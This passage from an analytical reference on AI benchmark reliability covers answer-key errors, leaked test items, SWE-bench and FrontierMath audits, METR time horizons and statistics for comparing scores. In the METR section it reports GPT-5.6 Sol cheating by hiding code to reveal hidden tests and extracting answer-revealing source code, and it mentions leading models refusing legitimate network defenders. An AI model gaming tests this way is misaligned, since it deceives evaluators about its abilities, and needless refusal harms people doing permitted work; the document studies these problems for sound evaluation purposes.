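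The best argument on the other side comes from biology. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help inexperienced people make biological weapons. Hindustan Times says that results like those on the virology test influenced such decisions. The first randomised laboratory trial then found no significant benefit to novices. Someone who prefers direct trials can argue that the proxy exaggerated the danger and that nearly any impressive score could trigger a rule based on "cannot rule out".

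Precautions also harm people doing legitimate work. Axios reports that many network defenders find that leading models refuse their requests, which is why OpenAI began offering vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol. In The Irish Times, Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind points out that the information needed for a bioweapon is also used to make an antidote or a vaccine. The value of H is also disputed. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the most serious warnings rest on limited evidence, because no AI-enabled attack on the scale people fear has happened, and that informed people still disagree about how worried to be.

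I think a proxy is fast enough to use when deciding when precautions should start, but a trial gives better evidence about whether they can be relaxed. How much to rely on each also depends on the field. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so there is little reason to rely on isolated hacking challenges when a whole simulated network is available. A biology trial needs a laboratory, months of work and well over a hundred volunteers, and it can only use a safe stand-in for the dangerous task.

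A trial meant to justify relaxing precautions also has to be large enough to detect the effect people fear. If 6.6% of novices complete the core tasks with the internet alone, a standard calculation shows that a trial needs about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. That is roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

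## Telling a real ceiling from a faulty test

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on two of Irregular's groups of hacking tasks, and the best parser of 2018 stopped at 95.13 on section 23. From these numbers alone, an evaluator can't tell how much either system still had to learn. The answer key may mark some right answers wrong, which holds scores down. Items may have leaked into the training data, which pushes scores up. The test may also lack items hard enough to make a good system fail, or the system may have mastered the skill. Several of these can be true of one benchmark, so each needs its own check:

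| Possible explanation | What to do | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty answer key | Sample items that leading systems fail and items that they pass. Have at least two experts answer them before seeing the key or a system's answer | The experts reject the key's answer, or can't agree on one |
| Leaked items | Ask the model for details of an item that the prompt leaves out, and write new items of the same kind | The model recites the details and scores lower on the new items |
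| No hard items left | Sort the items by difficulty and find where success starts to fall | The system still passes most of the hardest items |
| Mastery | Repair the key, then have other people write new and harder items | The score stays high, and experts disagree about the few errors left |

### How often annotators agree

The ceiling of a test is the highest score a perfect system could reach, given the errors and disagreements in the answer key. One way to estimate it is to have two people annotate the same text and count how often they agree. In an early trial by Marcus and colleagues for the Penn Treebank, annotators who tagged words for part of speech from scratch disagreed on 7.2% of them. When they corrected a program's tags instead, they disagreed on 4.1%. Some of that drop could come from shared errors, because two people also agree when both leave the same wrong tag in place.

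Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, measured how much this matters. Anchoring is people's tendency to give answers close to one they have already seen. Five MIT students with months of annotation experience made three answer keys for the same 360 sentences, which came from essays by learners of English. One key started from a student's own annotation, and the others started from the output of two parsers, Turbo and RBG. A different student then reviewed each starting version without knowing where it came from. These are the parsers' labelled attachment scores on each key:

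| Starting point of the key | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| A person's annotation | 82.29 | 82.05 |
| Turbo's output | 89.16 | 84.86 |
| RBG's output | 84.42 | 87.87 |

The two parsers scored almost the same on the answer key that people made from scratch, but each scored well above the other on the key that began as its own output. When annotators started from a parser's output, its count of labelled errors fell by about 36% on average. Each parser also scored two or three points higher on the other's key than on the from-scratch key, because the two parsers shared some mistakes. The keys that began as parser output were also worse. Another student, who compared the versions without knowing their origin, preferred the from-scratch version on more than 60% of the disputed heads.

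Section 23 may have some of the same bias, since its annotators started from Fidditch's output. The bias is probably weaker for phrases like "with the cracked phone", which Fidditch often left unattached.

Berzak and colleagues measured agreement without a parser's influence by having pairs of students annotate 300 sentences of section 23 from scratch. A separate reviewer then checked each version. The reviewed versions agreed on 94.17% of heads, 90.33% of heads with their labels, and 95.65% of part-of-speech tags. SyntaxNet scored 94.6% on heads that same year, slightly above the human figure, although the annotation schemes differed.

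It would be a mistake to treat 94.17% as the ceiling. If each version has a share e of its heads wrong, independently of the other, and the two rarely make the same mistake, then

(1 − e)² = 0.9417, so e ≈ 0.03

A perfect parser would score about 97% against either version, nearly three points above the two versions' agreement with each other. Mistakes the annotators share would lower this ceiling without lowering their agreement. Berzak and colleagues also point out that more training and better guidelines could raise agreement, so their figures are for skilled annotators using one particular manual.

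### An audit of a tagger's mistakes

Part-of-speech taggers had passed 97% accuracy years earlier, and many researchers believed that this was the limit of human consistency. In *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%* (2011), Manning suggests that the belief came from a note in early releases of the treebank that estimated its tagging error rate at about 3%. He doubted that taggers had reached a limit because they still made egregious mistakes. A tagger that got 97.3% of words right also tagged only about 56% of sentences without an error.

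Manning took 100 of the remaining errors from section 19 and sorted them by cause. When a case was unclear, he split it between two classes.

| Cause | Share of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key inconsistent | 28.0% | "the '30s", tagged about equally often as a number and as a plural noun |
| Needs more than the nearby words | 19.5% | "They set up absurd situations", where "set" could be present or past |
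| Tagger could plausibly have got it right | 16.0% | "overnight" in "market players overnight in Tokyo" |
| Answer key wrong | 15.5% | "Our market got hit", with "hit" tagged as a base form |
| No clear answer | 12.0% | "discontinued" in "discontinued operations" |
| Unfamiliar word or use | 9.0% | "slash" as a noun |

The answer key was plainly wrong in 15.5% of the cases, and either wrong or inconsistent in 43.5%. For a tagger that gets 2.7% of words wrong, the larger share is about 1.2 percentage points (2.7 × 0.435). Modeling English better would not reliably recover those points.

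One person's sorting of 100 errors gives only a rough estimate. Sampling error alone is about 7 points either way on the 15.5%. An audit of errors also misses every word where the tagger's label matches an error in the answer key, so an evaluator should include some items that were marked correct.

Some of the disagreement comes from the categories themselves. The treebank's earlier manual classifies "worth" as a preposition, while the later one classifies it mostly as an adjective. An author's comment in the later manual's source file reads "Sorry, there ain't no 'right' way for these." Annotators can still be consistent if somebody picks a convention. Manning notes that another tagging project, English Constraint Grammar, achieved up to 99.3% agreement, partly by having an exhaustive manual and partly by replacing hard decisions with simple rules. The supposed human limit of 97% was therefore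 largely due to one manual and the people using it.

### Gaining points from annotators' habits

Manning next wrote a couple of hundred rules that used the treebank's trees to correct its tags. He applied them to the training sentences, the development sentences he tested on, or both, and compared the results:

| Training tags | Test tags | Words right | Sentences entirely right |
|---|---|---|---|
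| Original | Original | 97.28% | 56.79% |
| Original | Corrected | 97.38% | 57.95% |
| Corrected | Original | 97.21% | 55.87% |
| Corrected | Corrected | 97.75% | 62.66% |

Cleaner training data lowered the score on the original test tags by only 0.07 points. Manning's explanation is that the ordinary tagger had learned patterns in the annotators' inconsistencies and scored higher by repeating them. He mentions an earlier finding by Adwait Ratnaparkhi that the annotator's name was one of the best predictors of how a word would be tagged. Learning such patterns can raise scores more when a benchmark has been in use for a long time.

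Suppose annotators handled 2% of the items inconsistently, choosing option A 70% of the time and option B otherwise. A system that guesses gets half of these items right. A system that has learned to answer A every time gets 70% of them right, which raises its overall score by

0.02 × (0.70 − 0.50) = 0.004

That is a gain of 0.4 points without any better knowledge of English. Manning's tagger improved by only 0.13 points, from 97.15 to 97.28, between its 2003 and 2010 versions.

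Some of the late progress on section 23 of the Penn Treebank may come from parsers learning the original annotators' habits. One way to check is to have new annotators bracket a few hundred of its sentences from scratch, following the same manual, and then score an older and a newer parser against both sets of annotations. If the newer parser's lead is smaller on the new set, some of its original lead came from those habits.

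### SWE-bench Verified and its 82 faulty problems

A coding benchmark uses automated tests as its answer key. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts check each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company checked whether the models or the problems were responsible for the slowdown.

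The audit covered 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 problems. The published percentages work out as follows:

- In 49 problems, the tests demanded one particular implementation. For example, one set of tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned.
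- In 26, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. In one case the original programmers had fixed three issues at once, but the description covered only one of them.
- The other 7 had various faults.

If no correct solution could pass these tests, the ceiling would be

(500 − 82) / 500 = 418 / 500 = 83.6%

The true ceiling could be higher or lower than 83.6%. OpenAI calls the faulty problems "extremely difficult or impossible", and a model might guess a name like "get_annotation" from the surrounding code, so an honest score could be higher. The engineers did not review the other 362 problems, and some of those may be faulty too, since o3 could have passed an unfair test by remembering the original fix.

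A score well above 84% therefore needs an explanation. The model may have seen the fixes during training, or its developer may have trained it on so many similar tests that it learned what their authors tend to demand, much as Manning's tagger learned the annotators' habits.

OpenAI found signs of a leak even below that level. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the parameter had been added around version 4.1 of Django, the software it was fixing.

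Successes on faulty problems can hide failures on sound ones, so a model just below the apparent ceiling may still have plenty of room to improve. Suppose a model solves about 404 problems, for a score of 80.9%, and 31 of those are faulty. It has solved 373 of the 418 sound problems, or 89%, and failed the other 45.

To look for leaks directly, OpenAI gave GPT-5 each problem with its fix and tests. GPT-5 then prompted three other models for up to 15 turns, trying to get details it had not given them. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced parts of the description and the fix word for word. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code. Every model tested reproduced material from at least some problems.

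Recitation proves that a model has seen the material, but not how much that raised its score. An evaluator can estimate the increase by comparing the model's score with its score on new problems of similar difficulty. Scoring the faulty problems separately can also help detect prior exposure, because a model that passes many of them probably knows something that the descriptions don't contain.

### Checking SWE-bench Pro and FrontierMath

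OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that benchmark in July 2026 and withdrew the recommendation. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Epoch AI also reviewed its own FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The audits differed in who did the checking:

| Benchmark | What they reviewed | Who made the judgement | Faulty items |
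|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 problems, chosen because o3 often failed them | At least six engineers per problem, then another team | 82 |
| SWE-bench Pro, agent review | 286 of 731 tasks, chosen by an automatic filter | AI agents, with a researcher's final decision | 200 |
| SWE-bench Pro, human review | The same 286 tasks | Five engineers per task | 249 |
| FrontierMath | All 350 problems | Human reviewers, after an AI-assisted check | 147 |

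OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* says that the engineers judged each SWE-bench Pro task before reading the AI system's analysis. This should reduce the anchoring that Berzak and colleagues measured, although the engineers saw only tasks that the filter had already flagged. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks.

The simple ceiling calculation fails on this benchmark. If all 249 tasks were impossible, no model could score above 482/731, or 66%, yet the best model had scored 80.3%. Some faults make a task easier. For about 69 of the tasks, the engineers' main complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Counting only the other 180 or so as impossible raises the ceiling to about 551/731, or 75%. A model that scores 80.3% has passed about 587 tasks, which is still about 36 more than this ceiling allows.

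If the engineers were right, the best model passed dozens of tasks with unfair tests or misleading descriptions. Leaks are one possible reason, but OpenAI's earlier probe found fewer and milder leaks on SWE-bench Pro than on Verified. Good guesses about what the tests required may explain many of the other passes, or the engineers may have judged some tasks too harshly. Before calculating a ceiling, an evaluator should separate faults that block correct answers from those that let wrong ones through.

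In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. The final count, after human review, was higher. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the 12 June update corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, a total of 42%.

Tier 4, the hardest part, had 50 problems, of which Epoch AI corrected 12 and removed 7. If correct answers to all 19 had been marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 31/50, or 62%. Anyone who saw models level off near 60% could easily have concluded that the models had reached the limit of their ability.

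The corrections raised scores but left rankings broadly similar, according to Epoch AI's statements in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. This would be expected if the errors had lowered every model's score by about the same amount. The old version was therefore fairly good for ranking models, but it understated how much of the mathematics they could do.

In September 2026, OpenAI cited a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra on the corrected Tier 4 of FrontierMath, which left the test saturated. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems. This access doesn't show that any problems leaked into training, but a score on problems the company has never had access to would be better evidence of mastery.

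### When the hard tasks run out

METR's best-known measure has no maximum, but it can still run out of hard items. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation estimates how long skilled people take over each of a set of software tasks, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time. In a simplified form, the curve is

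p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here p(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person t hours, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, the task length at which p is one half.

Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs some tasks that the model completes and some harder ones that it fails to estimate h. If the model succeeds at nearly everything, curves with very different values of h fit the results about equally well. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The next month, it estimated h for Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

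Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and it reported Claude Mythos Preview's horizon only as at least 16 hours. A lower limit is the honest way to report a result beyond the test's range.

Cheating made it harder to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. METR estimated the model's horizon at about 11, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts that involved cheating. The estimate is lower when those attempts count as failures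 than when they count as successes. METR did not consider any of the figures reliable.

In September 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. It adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review.

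One of the open-ended tasks was to design a new AI evaluation, and METR's staff did not consider any of the models' designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. These tasks leave plenty of room for improvement, but scoring them takes human judgement, so an evaluator again has to check how often the judges agree. A task that every model fails is also no better at distinguishing between models than one that every model passes.

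### How large a lead has to be

Even with a perfect key and no leaks, a score depends partly on which items happened to be in the test. For a score p on n independent items, the standard error and the usual 95% interval are

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n), and p ± 1.96 × SE

At 80% on 500 problems, the standard error is 1.8 points and the interval is about 3.5 points either way. The uncertainty of a difference between two models is larger, because both scores vary. If the two results are independent, this is roughly how far apart they must be before chance becomes an unlikely explanation:

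| Number of items | Both scores near 80% | Both scores near 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 points | 6 points |
| 500 | 5 points | 2.7 points |
| 2,000 | 2.5 points | 1.4 points |

The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified is large enough to pass this test, but a lead of one or two points on the same 500 problems is too small.

The number of items can also be misleadingly large, because one wrong attachment often causes others in the same sentence, so the words are not independent. Section 23 has about 57,000 words, and at 95% accuracy the formula gives an interval of 0.18 points either way. If errors within a sentence had a correlation of 0.1, it would widen to about 0.32 points.

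Repeating the same tasks only modestly reduces the uncertainty in a model's success rate. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks succeed half the time, six runs per task narrow the confidence interval by only about 15% compared with one run. With five tasks of this kind and six runs each, the success rate would still be uncertain by about 37 points either way. To reduce that uncertainty much further, METR needs more tasks rather than more runs.

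The formula also breaks down close to 100%. If a model solves 40 of 41 problems, the formula gives 97.6% plus or minus 4.7 points, a range that extends above 100%. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, gives a range from about 87% to 99.6%. Another model that solved 38 would score about five points lower but could easily be just as good.

As with reworded items, the comparison is more precise when both sets of answers are to the same questions. If model A alone solves a items and model B alone solves b, the evaluator calculates

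z = (a − b) / √(a + b)

A value above about 1.96 or below −1.96 is unlikely to be chance. In both of these cases, model A leads by 10 problems out of 500, or 2 points:

| Only A solves | Only B solves | z | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 2.24 | Yes |
| 35 | 25 | 1.29 | No |

If a developer publishes only the two totals, readers cannot tell these cases apart. They then have to use the wider margin of about 5 points, so a 2-point lead on 500 problems does not establish which model is better.

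## Deciding whether to keep, demote or retire a benchmark

In February 2026 two organisations made opposite decisions about SWE-bench Verified. On 12 February Epoch AI upgraded its software for running the benchmark and retested the main models, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*. Eleven days later OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores and recommended that other developers stop too. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5 to 10% of the problems had errors, a rate it called relatively low, while OpenAI's audit found serious faults in at least 16% of the 500 problems.

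An evaluator can keep running a benchmark as before or drop it, but it may instead be worth repairing or running for a more modest purpose, depending on which checks it has failed.

### Six warning signs

| Warning sign | What should prompt a decision | What it argues for |
|---|---|---|
| Falling conversion rate | Over the latest gains, the target rises less than half as much per point as it used to, or by nothing measurable | Demoting the benchmark |
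| Leaders no longer separated | The gap between first and fifth place is within the margin for chance | More items, or harder ones |
| Another route to the target | A system without the component does better on the target than the best system with it | Testing the target |
| Errors mostly in the answer key | Experts reject or dispute the key on more than half of the leading systems' errors | Repair |
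| Gains confined to the test's own domain | New systems remove less than half as large a share of errors on other material | Adding other material |
| Claims wider than the evidence | People cite the score for a target that nobody has measured with current systems | Narrowing the claim |

The numbers are rules of thumb, and nobody has tested them on a large set of benchmarks. They are mainly useful for getting an evaluator to commit to criteria before next year's scores arrive. The last sign is the easiest to address, since the benchmark itself may be fine.

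In *Deprecating Benchmarks*, San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025) give a longer list of reasons for retiring a benchmark and deliberately set no thresholds. Parsing would hardly suggest some of these reasons. A task can stop mattering, as unscrambling words arguably has for reasoning models, and the accepted meaning of a label can change. A benchmark's assumptions can also become outdated. Their example is the needle-in-a-haystack test, because real applications usually have to find several facts and reason over them.

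### When the signs appeared for parsing

| Year | Finding | Warning sign | Could an evaluator have acted on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | A newspaper-trained parser loses about six points on the Brown Corpus | Domain | Yes, by testing on other text |
| 2008 | A point of parsing accuracy adds about 0.25 points to protein extraction, and the last gains add nothing visible | Conversion rate | Yes, for that application |
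| 2009 | The best of five parsers finds 54% of long-distance links | Claims wider than the evidence | Yes |
| 2011 | The key is wrong or inconsistent in 43.5% of a sample of a tagger's errors | Answer key | Only as a hint, because the audit covered tags, not brackets |
| 2018 | BERT leads the understanding tests without a parser | Another route | Yes, within months |
| 2019 | Two parsers built on BERT score 95.6 and 95.7 on section 23 | Leaders not separated | Yes, but few system builders still needed the answer |
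| 2021 | Training models to parse barely helps them understand text | Conversion rate | Too late to change much |

By the end of 2009, an evaluator had enough published evidence to stop treating bracket F1 as a measure of language understanding, but not enough to drop it as a measure of parsing. Parsers did score lower on unfamiliar text, but McClosky and colleagues had recovered most of a similar loss by 2006. English parsing never met the first table's strict threshold for the domain sign. Even pretraining removed a fairly similar share of the errors on newspaper text and on other material.

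The sign that looks most obvious in hindsight is that there is another way to do the end task without full parsing. It first appeared in 1995, when most entrants in the Message Understanding Conferences extracted information with simple patterns instead of full parses. Retiring parsing then would have been premature, because in 2008 every parser that Miyao and colleagues tried still improved protein extraction by at least three points. The threshold therefore requires the other method to do better than parsing, not merely to exist, and BERT met that condition.

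The 2021 experiment is the most convincing of the seven, but nobody could have run it before pretrained models existed. In the late 1990s, a researcher could have run a simpler experiment by training a parser on a quarter of the newspaper trees, then on all of them, and rerunning an information extraction system with each version. That would have given a conversion rate ten years before the protein study did. So the evidence came late partly because of which experiments people chose to run.

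The leading parsers did not tie on section 23 until about 2019, so waiting for a tie would have meant reviewing the benchmark too late. System builders had already lost interest while scores were still rising and there were clear gaps between systems, a pattern that looks healthy on a leaderboard.

### Where parsing scores stayed useful

Some work requires the parse trees themselves, so a parsing score directly measures the quality of what people need. A linguist who studies how English word order changed over the centuries may need trees for millions of words of old letters and sermons, far more than anyone will mark by hand. The parser's accuracy then limits what the linguist can count. The linguist also needs function tags, which evalb ignores, so it is useful to score those tags separately, as in the Penn-Helsinki work.

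Parsing scores also remained useful for languages with little annotated text. A parser trained on treebanks was still slightly ahead of the best 2026 chat model on the Arabic dialects, and language models did much worse on the African languages. Someone building a treebank for such a language can have a program draft the trees and then correct them by hand, and the program's parsing score roughly indicates how much correction they will need. As Berzak and colleagues found, the corrected trees will favour that program when they are used as the answer key.

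The third use is diagnosis. Kummerfeld and colleagues sorted parsers' mistakes by type and learned which constructions to work on next. This use doesn't require any belief about language understanding.

### How long benchmarks last

A tie among the leaders was a poor guide to parsing's decline, but researchers have studied it more than the other signs because anyone can read it off a leaderboard. The largest early study, *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022), covered 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision from the website Papers With Code. Only about half had results from three or more dates, so many of them never caught on, rather than wearing out.

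Researchers took 654 benchmarks with a long enough record and sorted their 1,079 curves of best scores by shape. The largest group, 460 curves, rose steadily. Another 378 rose early and then levelled off, and the remaining 241 stayed flat for a long time and then jumped. The website that supplied the scores had only about a third of the record results that the researchers found in a sample of papers, so some curves may look flat because results are missing.

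Ott and colleagues also compared 20 popular datasets with 20 neglected ones. The popular ones covered more tasks, had more separate parts and were more likely to have a public leaderboard (35% had one, compared with none of the neglected datasets). To make a benchmark last, they recommend including many different parts or continuing to update it. This advice is sensible, but the comparison is evidence about what gets a benchmark adopted and can't show what makes one last.

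The newest large study is by Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They chose 60 text benchmarks, mostly from developers' reports and widely cited papers, and measured how tightly the five best models bunch together:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and saturation index = exp(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the first and fifth scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows. Akhtar and colleagues count an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation, which corresponds to a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated.

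The cut-off depends heavily on one choice. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, the researchers calculate the standard error as if a test with n items had only √n. Suppose the first and fifth models score 80% and 74% on 500 problems:

| Number of items in the formula | Standard error of the gap | Saturation index |
|---|---|---|
| √500, about 22 | 12.6 points | 0.80, high |
| 500 | 2.7 points | 0.006, very low |

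So the same six-point gap can count as a tie or as a clear separation. Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks kept much the same order under other settings, with rank correlations of about 0.9. But when the formula used all 500 items, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five. The index is better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding that a particular one is finished.

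Their findings on what prolongs a benchmark's use are more tentative than the abstract suggests:

- Age: 54.5% of benchmarks older than five years were saturated, against 42.9% of those under two years. The difference is not statistically significant, although age was one of the steadiest predictors when the researchers considered all the factors together.
- Size: larger tests were less saturated. Part of this follows from the formula, because more items shrink the standard error and so lower the index.
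- Hidden answers: private test sets did no better than public ones. There were only four private ones, though, so this is weak evidence against keeping answers secret.
- Question format: multiple-choice and open-ended tests saturated at similar rates.
- Who wrote the items: tests by experts seemed to last longer than crowdsourced ones of similar age.

The last finding is already becoming outdated. Akhtar and colleagues name ARC-AGI as an expert-made benchmark that had stayed difficult for models, but Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on its first version, according to ARC Prize's July 2026 report. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) has since applied the same index to seven writing benchmarks. The index is harder to apply to writing because the standard error above assumes a score similar to a percentage of right answers, and Akhtar and colleagues say that scores from judges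 need their own estimates of uncertainty.

They also distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top systems are tied but well below the ceiling. Stagnation may end when somebody finds a better method, so a tie at 30% is a much weaker reason to retire a test than a tie at 95%.

### The options and what they cost

| Option | Suits a benchmark when | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep as a measure of progress | Gains still reach the target and the leaders are apart | Researchers may spend years on points that have stopped mattering |
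| Demote to a regression check or diagnostic | Gains no longer mean much, but a sharp drop would | Somebody has to maintain it, and readers may go on citing it |
| Repair | The key is at fault and the task is still the right one | Expert time, and new scores for old systems |
| Replace with a harder version | The link to the target holds but the leaders are level | A broken time series, and faults nobody has found yet |
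| Replace with a test of the target | Systems no longer depend on the component, or its gains no longer carry over | Slow, expensive and often noisy |

A regression check is a test that developers rerun after each change to make sure nothing has got worse. A saturated benchmark can be used this way. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, notes that a benchmark may still serve as a coarse filter when the top models score about the same. If new models normally score 95% and the next one scores 80%, something has broken. Developers should ignore drops smaller than the margin for chance, which is about 2.7 points for 500 items when scores are near 95%.

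Repairing a benchmark takes more work than it sounds. OpenAI's engineers made 1,430 separate reviews of SWE-bench Pro tasks and still covered only about 40% of the benchmark. Old scores then need recalculating, which is easy if somebody saved the models' answers but may be impossible if nobody did and the model is no longer available. Bean and colleagues recommend that anyone who modifies an existing benchmark report results on both versions and explain each change. San Joaquin and colleagues also suggest putting a version number next to the benchmark's name everywhere, so that nobody compares scores from different versions.

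Even improving the software can make new scores incomparable with old ones. After Epoch AI upgraded the software in February 2026, models scored significantly higher on the same 484 problems. Its default graph therefore starts with the new version, because a line across the change would show a jump that didn't come from better models. Section 23 avoided most of this problem because the sentences and the scoring program hardly changed in over two decades.

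A harder version of a benchmark also leaves open whether the component skill matters. If builders had replaced section 23 with longer, more complex sentences in 2018, the leading parsers' scores would have spread out again, but question-answering systems would still have worked without parsers.

Testing the target directly avoids that problem, but METR (2026) needed hundreds of reviews by maintainers to do it, which is too many to repeat for every model release. The maintainers' decisions were also noisy, even for human code.

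San Joaquin and colleagues want a benchmark's retirement to come with a written notice. The notice should give the reasons and evidence, list the parts that remain valid, include guidance on reading past results, name an alternative, and provide a way to appeal. They also want outsiders such as government agencies to be able to issue one, because some benchmarks no longer have maintainers and developers have little reason to give up a test that makes their models look good.

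### Putting old and new tests on one scale

Replacing a benchmark need not end the record if some models take both the old test and the new one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use such models to place many benchmarks on a single scale. The work comes from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which also paid for it. It assumes that

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

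C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. A computer searches for the values that together best fit all the known scores.

Take an invented example with three models, in which both tests have a slope of 2 and the old test has a difficulty of 0:

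| Model | Old test | New test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50% | – | 0 |
| Middle | 88% | 27% | 1.0 |
| Late | – | 73% | 2.0 |

The middle model's 88% on the old test gives it a capability of 1.0. Since it scores only 27% on the new test, the new test must have a difficulty of 1.5. The late model's 73% on the new test then corresponds to a capability of 2.0, so we can compare the late model with the early one even though they never took the same test.

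One shared model is enough here only because the example assumes the slopes. Estimating the new test's slope takes at least two shared models, and more in practice because every score has some error. These models should take both tests before scores on the old one approach 100%. Near 50%, one point on the old test corresponds to 0.02 units of capability, but the step from 98% to 99% corresponds to 0.35 units, so a single lucky answer can shift the link between the tests.

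Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with three or fewer benchmark results. They fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They suspect that the method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

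As a check, they used capability to predict METR's time horizons and got an R² of 0.85, where 1 is perfect. The median for single benchmarks was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², so its predictions were worse than guessing the average time horizon for every model. The samples were small, but the negative result is another reason to doubt that SWE-bench Verified scores track wider ability.

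A linked scale carries over the faults of the tests that go into it and reduces each model to one number. Kearns found that the main factor behind a large set of benchmarks mostly reflected model size, so a linked scale probably measures general capability more than any component skill. It would also be a bad way to move from a proxy to its target. GPT-5 passed SWE-bench's tests on 61 of METR's 95 problems and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker. A scale that treated the tests and the maintainers' reviews as measures of the same thing would obscure that difference. For this kind of replacement, an evaluator should publish both scores and the conversion rate between them.

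### Three decisions

The table below is this reference's own application of the six signs. Each column uses only evidence from up to about that date.

| Sign | Parsing F1, 2010 | SWE-bench Verified, early 2026 | Multiple-choice biology tests, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion rate | Low in one application, flat at the top | Merge rate well below the test score, and perhaps rising more slowly | No significant benefit to novices in the one randomised trial, which was too small to exclude a doubling |
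| Leaders separated? | Yes | Only when the lead is about 5 points or more | Unclear without current scores for several models |
| Another route? | Yes, but parsers still helped | No, a model still has to fix the code | Not seen |
| Answer key | Not audited for brackets | At least 82 faulty problems, and leaked fixes | Many errors in at least one older test |
| Domain | Loses points outside newspapers | 12 Python projects | Written answers, no laboratory work |
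| Claims | Too wide | Too wide | Too wide when cited as a measure of danger |
| **Decision** | **Keep for parsing, demote as evidence of understanding** | **Demote to a regression check, and test the target** | **Keep as an early warning, and run a larger trial** |

In 2010, a short notice about the parsing benchmark could have said that bracket F1 ranks parsers on edited news, that gains may not help an application, and that anyone who claims otherwise should report results from an application and from another kind of text. Few parser developers would have had to change their work, because the notice would have ruled out only the claims about understanding.

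The decision about SWE-bench is a closer call than OpenAI's announcement makes it look. METR also had maintainers read 31 patches that had failed the automated tests, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one problem. With so few problems, the true share with a wrongly rejected patch could be anywhere from about 1% to 18%. The finding seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, in which many tests rejected correct solutions. This may be partly because the maintainers also judged style, so they could reject a patch that worked, and because OpenAI's engineers looked only at problems that its o3 model often failed.

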